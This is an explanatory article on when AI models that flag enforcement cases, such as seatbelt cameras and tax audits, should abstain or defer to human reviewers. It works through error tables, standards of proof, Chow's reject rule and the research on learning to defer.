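# When AI systems that feed enforcement decisions should abstain or defer to humans

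## How a model's output becomes a penalty

Public bodies use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past examples, to search photographs, satellite images, tax returns and other records for possible breaches of the law. The model scores each case and flags it as a possible violation if the score is high enough. Some flags lead to a fine, a stopped benefit or an arrest, but others should not. To hold those back, a system can abstain, which means making no prediction on a case, or defer, which means passing the case to a person to decide. How much either option protects people depends on where in the procedure it is used and what the person at that point can find out.

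The use of AI in enforcement is widespread, most visibly in taxation. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), which draws on a survey of tax administrations in more than 50 countries, reports that over 90% had adopted AI or were introducing it in 2023, up from over 40% in 2018. Their leading use was detecting fraud and evasion. In Brazil, the federal police's Brasil MAIS programme searches satellite images for new clearings and mines. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Crime Enforcement* (2026), nearly 730 institutions and about 130,000 users have access to the programme, which generates tens of thousands of alerts a month. These adoption figures do not show what happens after an alert.

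### From photograph to fine

Suppose a motorway camera photographs a car, and a model scores the photo 0.83 for an unbelted front passenger. The agency has set the system to flag any photo that scores above a threshold of 0.60, so it flags this one. The example is invented, but the stages that follow are common.

The system could abstain as early as the detection stage. Glare on the windscreen or a dark belt over a dark coat may make it unclear whether a passenger is belted, and a system that can abstain would then return no answer. Someone must still decide what to do with these pictures. If the agency discards them, nobody acts when a passenger was unbelted. If a person reviews them, the abstention becomes a deferral.

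Next the agency must link the image to a person. For a vehicle, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner. Other schemes match a face to a name, or a patch of bare ground to a landowner. If the software misreads a character on a plate, the fine goes to the wrong person, even if the offence was detected correctly. A plate with one doubtful character is therefore a good case for deferring to a human, because a clerk can check the car's make and colour against the register.

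At the desk check, a reviewer opens the picture and either upholds or overrides the flag. Reviewers are sometimes unsure too, and a sensible procedure lets them say so, then either sends the case to a second reviewer or drops it.

If the flag is not dismissed, the agency posts a notice, though it can still hold the notice back when the file as a whole looks odd. AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that some people in Western Australia received several fines on one day for the same offence, and that the state later waived some of them. A rule that defers any second notice within a day would have sent both notices to a person for review before either went out.

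The fine and any licence points usually take effect without a new decision, once the owner pays or the deadline passes. Penalties add up, and the running total can serve as another trigger for deferral. Switzer, an Australian finance site, mentions a driver with an exemption from wearing a seatbelt whose fines came to almost A$20,000. The final stage is the appeal, in which an official or a court looks at the case again. Unlike every earlier deferral, an appeal happens only if the recipient of the fine asks for it.

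The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives counts for the steps from model output to fine in the state's phone and seatbelt camera system in 2024. The model made 208.4 million assessments (one photograph can yield two, one for the phone and one for the seatbelt) and screened out 98.7% of them. Staff at the company that runs the cameras checked the 2.7 million it flagged and passed on 137,000. Two officials at the state revenue office reviewed each of those, and the state issued 114,000 fines, including some it later withdrew, or roughly one for every 24 assessments flagged.

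### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest design lets the model decide alone. At 0.83 the notice goes out, and nobody looks at the picture.

In another design, the model makes a recommendation on every case and a person decides each one. This suits a benefits office with a few hundred files a week, but not a road camera program. At five seconds a picture, Queensland's 208.4 million assessments in a single year would take about 290,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work for one person.

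The remaining design lets the model decide some cases and defer the rest. The agency might clear everything below 0.30 automatically, send notices automatically above 0.95, and give a reviewer whatever falls between, including the passenger at 0.83. Officials tend to say there is a "human in the loop" both here and when the model recommends an outcome on every case, but the reviewer's job is different. A reviewer who gets a recommendation on every case always sees the model's answer and handles mostly easy cases, while one who gets only the deferred cases handles hard ones and may or may not see the score.

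In Queensland, the model can clear a driver on its own but must defer to humans before anyone is fined, however high its score. The model alone can therefore let a violation pass, but an innocent driver is fined only if the reviewers also make a mistake. How well this protects drivers depends on the reviewers. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, argued that many risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly (automation bias) or use it to reduce their own responsibility. In Queensland, the company's staff rejected about 95% of the flags they checked, and about 17% of the cases that reached the revenue office ended without a fine. These rates rule out rubber-stamping, in which human approval almost never changes the outcome,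 across the chain as a whole, but they don't show whether the reviewers rejected the right pictures.

### Counting the errors

The two errors that matter here are wrongful penalties, which are imposed on people who committed no violation, and missed violations, which are real violations that lead to no action. To see how these errors arise, suppose the motorway camera takes 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show a real violation. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations, is then 1%. Suppose also that the model flags 90% of the real violations and 1% of the lawful cases.

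| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No violation | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 99% of lawful drivers, and still more than half of its flags are false. Its confirmation rate, the share of flags that prove correct when someone checks them (statisticians call this precision), is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. Lawful drivers outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of error among them produces a great many flags. If b is the base rate, t the share of real violations that the model flags and f the share of lawful cases that it flags, then

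confirmation rate = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

On a road where one case in 1,000 is a violation, the same model has a confirmation rate of about 8%. An agency cannot assume that the rate it measures in one district will hold in another.

Raising the threshold flags fewer lawful drivers but misses more violations. If a threshold of 0.90 cut the flags to 700 real violations and 100 lawful drivers, the confirmation rate would rise to 88%, but missed violations would rise from 100 to 300.

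A false flag becomes a wrongful penalty only if reviewers fail to catch it at the desk check. Suppose that, at the original threshold, reviewers dismiss 940 of the 990 false flags and mistakenly dismiss 20 of the 900 true ones. The agency then issues 930 penalties, 50 of them wrongful, and misses 120 violations in all.

No real agency has the whole table, because it learns about the flags it checks and very little about the cases it clears. Appeals do not fill the gap, as Western Australia's seatbelt fines show. According to the motoring site WhichCar, the state issued 53,890 of these fines in about six months to April 2026. Of the recipients, 3,381 asked for a review, and 2,043 notices were ultimately void. That is 60% of the challenges and 3.8% of the fines, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful penalties. The 60% is almost certainly too high, because people with good grounds are more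 likely to challenge. The 3.8% could be too high, because some cancellations concerned repeated fines and not false detections, or too low, because an unknown number of people with good grounds paid. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a statement critical of the state government, raises the case of people who paid and then saw others have identical fines withdrawn.

### Physical facts and legal violations

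The table treats a correct detection as a violation, but often it is not one. A model can detect a physical fact, such as a strap that does not cross a chest or a patch of forest that has gone. A violation also depends on legal conditions, few of which are visible in the image. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, report that Wisconsin officials confirmed 64 cases of manure on winter fields flagged by a satellite model, but found only 11 to be violations. The rules can depend on whether a farm spread manure on 31 January or 1 February, or whether it has 999 animal units or 1,001.

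Permission is one such condition. According to the Global Initiative, whether an activity is illegal depends on factors that data rarely capture, such as local licences, customary land use and seasonal variation. The driver's seatbelt exemption is another example.

The rule itself may also have changed. On some English motorways the speed limit varies with traffic, and the cameras updated later than the roadside signs. Drivers who lawfully sped up when the limit rose from 40 to 50 miles per hour could therefore trigger a camera still set to 40. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports 2,650 erroneous activations since 2021 and says that more than 36,000 drivers had speed awareness courses cancelled. The cameras recognised the cars and measured their speeds correctly, but compared those speeds with the wrong limit.

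Another question is who is responsible for what the camera detected. McArthur (2026), in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*, describes a Queensland magistrate dismissing a driver's fine for a passenger who had slipped the seatbelt under an arm mid-trip. An agency may also lack the authority to use the evidence. The Australian Capital Territory stopped issuing seatbelt fines after discovering that the document authorising its cameras did not properly cover seatbelt offences. By then, people had paid or otherwise resolved about 6,500 fines, according to 4X4 Australia.

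A model's confidence score doesn't account for legal exemptions or changes to a speed limit. A model can correctly give a 99% confidence score that a driver is not wearing a seat belt when that driver is exempt. A rule that defers only low-confidence cases would let the fine go out. Catching the exemption requires a check against other records, such as a register of exemptions or a log of speed-limit changes, or a reviewer with access to those records. In Queensland, software crops the pictures for privacy before the company's staff look at them. This is a reasonable precaution, but a reviewer who has only the cropped photograph can confirm little beyond what the model detected.

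### Who bears the risk of error

An enforcement model can miss a violation or flag an innocent person. A spam filter makes the same two kinds of error, but its user can switch it off, which a driver cannot do with a traffic camera they did not choose. The two errors also harm different people, and to different degrees. Missing a seatbelt violation slightly weakens deterrence for the public, whereas a wrongful fine deprives one innocent person of money, time and perhaps a licence. With a toxic discharge into a river, the missed violation may do more harm than a wrongful penalty.

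Some penalties are hard to reverse. After the motorway errors, the UK government promised in a written statement to Parliament to refund wrongly fined drivers, remove licence points and take steps to remedy incorrect prosecutions. A government can return money and remove points, but it cannot undo a night in a cell or, in most cases, restore a job that a driver lost along with their licence.

Courts use standards of proof to account for errors that harm one side more than the other. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about the proof a state needs to confine someone to a mental hospital, the US Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, so the claimant need only show that their case is more likely than not to be true (the "balance of probabilities", or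 "preponderance of the evidence" in the US). In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all the risk, so the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For confinement, the Court required an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, because an individual should not bear an equal share of the risk when the possible injury to them is much greater than any harm to the state.

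Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than any of these. It requires specific grounds but far less than proof, and it allows police to stop someone briefly and make inquiries, but it does not justify a penalty. So a score of 0.83 might be more than enough to open a file but not enough to support a fine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* surveys the view that legal standards of proof can be expressed as probability thresholds. On this view, the balance of probabilities means anything above 0.5, clear and convincing evidence means 0.75 to 0.8, and proof beyond reasonable doubt means something like 0.95. The cut-off depends on how harmful it is to wrongly find against someone compared with wrongly clearing them. The main difficulty is that a high probability may not amount to proof. In one well-known puzzle, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a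 guard, and nothing more is known. Any prisoner picked at random is guilty with probability 0.99, yet most people balk at convicting him. The question is still disputed, and defenders of the probabilistic view reply that all evidence, including eyewitness testimony, works by placing a person in a class of similar cases. Some American appeal courts have also upheld convictions that rested on a DNA database match alone.

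How an enforcement model's score can be used depends largely on the evidence behind it. The seatbelt photograph shows this passenger in this car, so a magistrate can look at it and ignore the 0.83. A tax model that scores a return by its likeness to those of past evaders has no comparable evidence about the taxpayer, and its output looks more like the prisoner's 0.99. That score can justify an audit, which may then find such evidence. The Global Initiative expects that in many jurisdictions AI outputs will not meet evidentiary thresholds in the near term and will serve as intelligence for investigators rather than as material for prosecution.

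Fines by notice largely bypass these safeguards, because no court applies any standard to a fine that the recipient pays without contesting it. The desk check was probably the last time anyone weighed the evidence for most of the roughly 50,000 Western Australian fines that nobody asked the state to review.

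## The mathematics of abstaining and deferring

An agency that assigns a number to the harm from each kind of mistake can calculate its thresholds instead of guessing them. The calculation starts from p, the probability that a case is a violation. For now, assume the model's score equals p, so that 83% of the pictures scored 0.83 show an unbelted passenger.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow called abstaining "rejecting", a term still common in the literature. An error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and a rejection carries a fixed penalty c. If the machine's best answer has an 83% chance of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 0.17, which is better than rejecting only if c is greater than 0.17. The machine should therefore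 answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

With two possible answers, the rule splits the scores into three zones. At c = 0.1, the machine answers "violation" above 0.9 and "no violation" below 0.1, and it rejects everything between, including the passenger at 0.83. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't have to estimate the exact probability, only which zone it falls in. If the rejection cost c is 0.5 or more, the middle zone disappears, because choosing the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

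In this form the rule treats both errors alike, which enforcement rarely can. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful penalty, and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, a missed violation. Take an agency that must either penalise or dismiss. Penalising is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, while dismissing costs p × C_FN. Penalising is the cheaper choice when p is above

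C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the passenger at 0.83 is not fined. A ratio of 19 to 1 gives 0.95, the figure legal probabilists attach to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The formula can also be used to find the ratio a threshold implies. An agency that fined everyone who scored above 0.60 would be treating a wrongful penalty as only 1.5 times as bad as a missed violation, even if nobody there had chosen that ratio.

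### Selective prediction

A human review and a wrongful fine can be hard to measure on the same scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note this difficulty for losses in different units, and they analyse designs that don't need a common scale. These designs are forms of selective prediction, in which the model answers only when it is likely to be right. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. An agency can cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk.

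Here is an invented batch of 1,000 pictures, sorted by the model's confidence in its answer. The last two columns show the results if the model answers the pictures in that row and every row above it.

| Confidence | Pictures | Expected errors | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 100 | 15 | 90% | 3.4% |
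| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 100% | 7.1% |

If an agency tolerates 2% errors or requires 80% coverage, the result is the same: the model answers 80% of the pictures and gets 2% of those wrong. An agency that counts a rejection as a tenth as bad as an error also gets this result, because it rejects the pictures with confidence 0.85 and 0.60. Franc and colleagues prove that whichever way the agency states its aim, the best rule is to reject the cases whose expected loss exceeds some threshold. Returns diminish as more pictures are rejected. Rejecting the least certain 100 avoids 40 errors and the next 100 avoids 15, but the 200 after that avoid only 10.

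When the target error rate falls between two rows, the optimal rule has to choose some cases at random. To hold errors to 1.5%, for example, the model could answer only about 85 of the 200 pictures scored 0.95, and nothing in their identical scores distinguishes which 85 to answer. Such ties are rare when scores are finely graded, but an agency that sorts its cases into a few coarse bands could end up choosing at random which drivers get a human review.

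A single error rate is also a poor target for enforcement. On a road where 1% of cases are violations, a model that dismisses everything has full coverage and an error rate of 1%, even though it misses every violation. The agency needs separate limits on wrongful penalties and missed violations.

All of these rules assume exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A model can also be confident about something it has never seen. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for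 cases the model cannot tell apart, such as a dark belt on a dark coat, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike its training data, such as a picture from a new camera with a different lens. A threshold on the ordinary confidence score may not catch novel cases, so they call for a separate check on how closely the picture resembles the training data.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's fixed cost c leaves out what happens to a case after the machine rejects it. If a flawless reviewer settled every such case, c would be the cost of a review. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule that covers unequal costs: reject whenever the expected loss from the model's answer is at least c. Suppose the loss is 10 for a wrongful penalty, 1 for a missed violation and 0.2 for a review. If p is the probability of a violation,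 the expected loss is at least 0.2 for dismissing when p is 0.20 or higher, and for penalising when p is 0.98 or lower. The agency should therefore defer cases where p is from 0.20 to 0.98.

Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake. Suppose that one wrongly confirms 5% of innocent cases and misses 20% of real violations. The average costs are now

- dismiss: p
- penalise: 10(1 − p)
- defer: 0.2 + 0.05 × 10(1 − p) + 0.20 × p = 0.7 − 0.3p

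Deferring costs less than dismissing once p passes 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. It costs less than penalising until p reaches 9.3/9.7, or about 0.96. The same steps give the range for other reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrongly confirms | Misses | Cost of deferring | Deferring is best for p between |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawless | 0% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| Careful | 5% | 20% | 0.7 − 0.3p | 0.54 and 0.96 |
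| Hasty | 50% | 10% | 5.2 − 4.9p | 0.88 and 0.94 |
| Confirms everything | 100% | 0% | 10.2 − 10p | never |

Whether the agency should defer a picture depends on who would review it. At a violation probability of 0.83, the expected loss is 0.83 for dismissing the case and 1.70 for issuing an automatic fine. Deferring to the careful reviewer reduces the expected loss to 0.45, so the agency should defer. Deferring to the hasty reviewer gives 1.13, so the agency should drop the case. Deferring to someone who confirms everything gives 1.90, the loss from an automatic fine plus the loss assigned to the review.

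There is a simple test of whether a reviewer is worth having at all. Add the share of innocent cases that the reviewer wrongly confirms to the share of real violations that the reviewer misses. If a stands for that sum and r for the price of a review, deferring is best for some cases only when

r < (1 − a) × C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN).

At the costs used here, the sum must be below 0.78. It is 0.25 for the careful reviewer and 0.60 for the hasty one. It is 1 for a reviewer who tosses a coin, confirms everything or dismisses everything, because none of these approaches adds information about the case.

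The table's row for the careful reviewer also shows that more review is not always better. If an agency deferred every case scoring 0.30 or more, the expected loss for a case at 0.30 would be 0.61, compared with 0.30 if it dismissed the case. For a case at 0.99, the expected loss is 0.10 if the agency penalises automatically and 0.40 if it defers. Half of that 0.40 comes from the review itself, and nearly all the rest comes from the reviewer letting one violator in five go. On these figures, Queensland's rule that no fine goes out without human confirmation would add 0.30 to the expected loss for each such case. The state may still think the rule worthwhile, since the score takes no account of exemptions and the calculation gives no weight to a driver's interest in having a person look at the evidence.

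### Learning to defer

A reviewer's error rates probably vary from picture to picture. Someone may be excellent on daylight photographs and poor on night ones, and the best thresholds then differ between day and night. Learning to defer trains a model to decide case by case whether to answer or defer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method and illustrated it with a model that is bad at detecting one unpigmented form of skin cancer. The model should still answer in those cases if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, although a rule based only on the model's confidence would send those patients to the doctor.

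The method trains the model on the errors of the whole system. Let r be 1 for a case that the model defers and 0 for a case that it answers. Then

system loss = average of [(1 − r) × model's loss + r × reviewer's loss].

If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues therefore describe rejection as a special case.

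They tested the idea on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, by predicting who would reoffend. A second model with one extra piece of information simulated the human decision-maker. In one experiment they made this simulated human unreliable by flipping its answers for younger defendants 30% of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the first model. The deferring model learned to send it fewer of the younger defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the first model or the simulated human alone. At every rate of deferral, they were also more accurate than a model that deferred based on its own confidence. We can infer little about real officials from the size of the gain, because the extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of what the first model was trying to predict.

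Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for the case in which all errors cost the same. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If x is what the model sees, the condition is

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ highest P(answer | x).

The reviewer may have information that is not in x, such as a register of exemptions, and can then outperform even a model that makes perfect use of x.

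This rule can go badly wrong for an enforcement agency, because the party that is right more often may still do more harm through its mistakes. For example, the careful reviewer from the table catches 80% of violators and clears 95% of the innocent. For pictures at 0.90, that makes the reviewer right about 81.5% of the time and the model right about 90% of the time. The rule therefore leaves the case with the model, which issues a fine at an average loss of 1.00, although deferring would reduce the loss to 0.43. Mozannar and Sontag give a more general version that accepts any loss for any action, so an agency could enter its ratio of 10 to 1, but much of the later work counts all errors equally.

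### A loss that software can minimise

Training software improves a model by many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss offers it no such direction, because a small adjustment usually changes no decision at all. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag start from an ordinary classifier, which has one output for each possible answer, and add one more output for "defer". A function called softmax turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. On each training case the loss is

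−log(share of the true answer) − [reviewer was right] × log(share of "defer"),

where the bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. Training thus rewards the true answer on every case, and rewards deferral only where the reviewer got the case right.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the real system loss, given unlimited data and a model free to take any form. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that an extension of Madras and colleagues' loss is not. When they used that extension to train a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the model learned never to defer.

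The optimal rule suggests an easier method, which is to train the most accurate classifier possible, estimate separately how often the reviewer is right, and compare the two. This can fail when the model is too simple to fit every case. Imagine 600 cars and 400 lorries, half of each with an unbelted occupant. Violations appear in the brighter pictures of cars and the darker pictures of lorries. The model cannot tell cars from lorries when it classifies, and it can learn only one brightness rule. The reviewer is always right about cars but right only half the time about lorries. If the agency trains the model on its own, the model learns the rule for cars, because there are more of them, and gets every lorry wrong. A separate deferral rule then sends the lorries to the reviewer, who makes 200 mistakes. If the model had instead learned the rule for lorries and left the cars to the reviewer,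 there would have been no mistakes.

Mozannar and Sontag use a geometric version of this example, with two groups of cases and a model that can draw only one straight boundary. The person classifies the larger group perfectly, so the model should use its boundary to classify the smaller one. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue more generally that the model should make up for the person's weaknesses, even if this lowers its own average accuracy.

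In 200 simulated trials of the two-group problem, joint training beat the separate recipe by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only after Mozannar and Sontag altered the loss so that the model was no longer trained to classify the cases that the person gets right. With the original loss, which they had proved consistent, joint training did no better than the separate recipe. The proof assumes a model that can take any form, but the model in these trials could separate the classes only with a straight line.

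Another of their experiments, on detecting hateful or offensive tweets, measured the gap in false-positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, and a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of 0.03. Combining the two with the separate recipe increased the gap to 0.449, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. An agency that adds an even-handed reviewer to a biased model therefore cannot assume that the result will be fairer, and has to measure wrongful flags by group in the combined system.

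### Estimates above 100%

A deferral system can also estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right. An agency needs that estimate to weigh the downside of deferring a case or to choose between reviewers. Systems trained with the first softmax loss estimated this probability poorly.

The problem arises because the shares must add up to 1. Say that a picture's true probabilities are 0.7 for a violation and 0.3 for none, and that the reviewer has a 0.8 chance of being right. Over many such pictures, the average loss gives the three logarithms weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. It is lowest when the shares are in proportion to these weights, and since the weights total 1.8, the shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. In general, a reviewer with a chance q of being right gets a deferral share of s = q / (1 + q). The software therefore recovers q by computing

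q = s / (1 − s).

A reviewer who is always right has a share of 0.5. But softmax can produce any share between 0 and 1, and a share of 0.6 gives q = 1.5, an impossible 150% chance of being right.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the estimated probability of the reviewer being right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of test pictures in a CIFAR-10 simulation. The simulated reviewer was right 75% of the time on half the classes and 20% on the rest. Capping the estimate at 1 still left it overconfident, with an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. Their alternative, the one-vs-all loss, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each answer and for whether the reviewer is right, so the estimate for the reviewer always lies between 0 and 1. It cut the average gap to 3.0 points and is still consistent,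 but the model's probabilities for the different answers no longer need to add up to 1.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proved that the fault affects every loss of this family that treats deferral as just another answer, and showed that softmax itself was not the cause. Deferral differs from the answers because only one answer can be true, while the model and the reviewer can both be 95% likely to be right. The paper's asymmetric version applies softmax to the answers alone and scales the deferral output separately, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 without changing which option scores highest.

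On a hate-speech dataset, the asymmetric loss had an average calibration gap of 1.5 points, against 4.0 for the original softmax loss and 1.7 for one-vs-all. On ImageNet-16H, a set of deliberately degraded photographs, the gap was 8.1 points for the asymmetric loss, 22.9 for the original and 11.6 for one-vs-all. The asymmetric loss clearly helps, but an 8-point error in a reviewer's estimated accuracy is enough to move a threshold. Cao and colleagues also found that the model trained with the original loss deferred more cases than necessary. On the hate-speech data, their model answered 82% of cases, compared with 70% for the original, and the system made slightly fewer errors.

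### Stronger guarantees and several experts

An agency trains a particular kind of model, so it needs a guarantee that holds for that kind. One such guarantee is realizable consistency, which means that if some model of the chosen kind would bring the system's errors to zero, minimising the surrogate finds one that does. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, showed that neither the first softmax loss nor the one-vs-all loss has this property, which explains the disappointing result in the two-group simulation. They proposed a loss that has it, but could not establish whether that loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They also gave losses that keep both guarantees when the penalty for deferring varies with the case, so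 that it can include the price of a review, and they bounded how far the system can be from the best achievable when training stops short of the minimum, as it always does in practice.

These guarantees apply at the minimum of the loss, which can be hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, for models that draw straight boundaries, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a model and deferral rule that together do slightly better than guessing, even when a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP differs from RP, a standard conjecture in computer science. An exact method works on datasets of moderate size, which may be enough for an agency with a few thousand double-checked cases.

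Most agencies can send a case to more than one person. The optimal rule extends easily to several experts. The system finds the expert most likely to be right and defers if that expert is at least as good as the model. Training a system to do this is harder. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts in two settings. In one, the model and the deferral rule are trained together. In the other, the model already exists and only the routing has to be learned, as when an agency buys its detector from a contractor. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the approach to predictions of quantities, which could include an amount of unpaid tax.

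Even a consistent loss can train badly as the number of experts grows. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, attribute this to scoring answers and experts on one common scale. The original softmax loss adds a reward for every expert who is right. If six out of eight are right about a picture, that picture counts seven times as much in training as it would in an ordinary classifier. Pictures on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where it matters least who decides. A later loss rewards only the top-scoring correct expert, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist in a rare kind of case may never be chosen.

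Their own loss estimates each expert separately. Its guarantee does not weaken as experts are added, provided each keeps the same weight in training. In tests on two image datasets and one of forest cover types, it was the only method that improved on the classifier alone every time. None of these tests involved enforcement decisions. For an agency, the protection of rare specialists may be most useful, since the training data will contain few cases relevant to an officer who knows the exemptions for farm vehicles.

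### Costs, truth and the unchanging reviewer

The calculations so far assumed that the costs were known. With the careful reviewer, lowering the cost of a wrongful penalty from 10 to 3 changes the deferral range to 0.37–0.87, and raising it to 20 changes the range to 0.67–0.98. A driver at 0.90 would get an automatic fine at a cost of 3 and a human review at 10. The cost also varies between drivers, because only some could lose a licence or a job. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* avoids setting costs by limiting how many cases of each class the model may abstain on, then choosing the rule that best separates the classes. This helps an agency that is surer of how many cases its staff can review than of how much weight each error deserves. But whoever sets the limits is still deciding how to balance the two errors.

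Learning to defer also needs training cases with both a reviewer's decision and the correct answer, and Mozannar and colleagues stress that these must be separate. In their medical example, three or more radiologists agree on the true diagnosis, and another radiologist supplies the reviewer's decision. If an agency saves money by treating its reviewers' decisions as correct, their estimated accuracy is 100%, and the system learns to defer even to a reviewer who approves everything. Even careful labels can record the wrong thing. If they record whether a belt was visible but not whether the passenger had an exemption, the system learns whether it or the reviewer is better at spotting belts, not at identifying violations.

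Finally, the theory treats the reviewer as a fixed part of the system. Madras and colleagues model the decision-maker as an unchanging black box, and Mozannar and colleagues as a fixed function from what the person sees to what they decide. But if an agency measures its reviewers' error rates on a random sample and then sends them only the doubtful cases, those rates may change, because glare that makes a picture hard for the model to classify may make it hard for them too. If the careful reviewer's errors rose to 30% of innocent cases and 40% of real violations on the doubtful pictures, the range in which deferring is worthwhile would shrink from 0.54–0.96 to 0.89–0.92. Error rates may also change with the length of the queue, or because the reviewer knows that the model has abstained.

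Researchers have started to relax this assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time, and it cites another 2026 method that allows for fatigue. Until such methods have a track record in enforcement, an agency can mix cases with known answers into those its reviewers receive, use them to remeasure the reviewers' error rates, and recalculate its thresholds when those rates change.

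## Deferral when reviewers are few and outcomes go unseen

The thresholds derived so far assume that every review has the same cost, 0.2 in the running example, and that someone is free to do it. A real agency has a fixed number of staff, but the number of flags changes daily. It also learns the truth only about the cases someone checks, which distorts the data it uses to set thresholds.

### A price that rises with the queue

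The careful reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of innocent cases and misses 20% of violations. Before counting the review itself, sending this reviewer a picture scored 0.90 lowers the expected loss by 0.67 compared with the better automatic decision. The reduction is 0.58 for a score of 0.83, 0.41 for 0.70 and 0.28 for 0.60. All four reductions exceed the 0.2 that a review adds to the loss, so with unlimited staff the agency should defer all four pictures.

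Suppose, however, that the reviewer can check only 100 pictures a day. On a quiet day, 25 pictures arrive at each score, and the reviewer checks them all. On a busy day, 100 arrive at each score, so the reviewer has time only for those at 0.90. Checking the passenger at 0.83 instead of one of those would save 0.58 but give up a saving of 0.67. A review must now save at least 0.67 to be worthwhile, up from 0.2, so the agency should dismiss the passenger's case. Economists call the 0.67 a shadow price, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the reviewer's time.

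If the agency deferred all 400 pictures every day, the queue would grow by 300 a day. After ten days, a new picture would wait 30 days for a decision.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, turn this trade-off into a rule for a social media platform. Their model sees only what type of post has arrived, and a human review reveals whether that particular post is harmful. Let r be the average loss per period from the better automatic decision (keep or remove), and ℓ the number of periods for which people go on viewing the post. Without a review, the post costs rℓ on average. The platform sends it to the reviewers when

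β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a constant that converts the loss into a queue length.

They tested the rule in a simulation with two types of post, one usually harmless and one borderline. With their recommended β and a post lifetime of 500 periods, the rule defers a usually harmless post only if at most one of its type is waiting, and a borderline post only if at most five are. Staffing varied between nine reviewers and two. Even nine could handle only 0.45 posts per period, while 0.6 arrived. The rule's average loss stayed close to that of an idealised system with no waiting. Five rules that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing, did much worse. Their excess loss generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in view.

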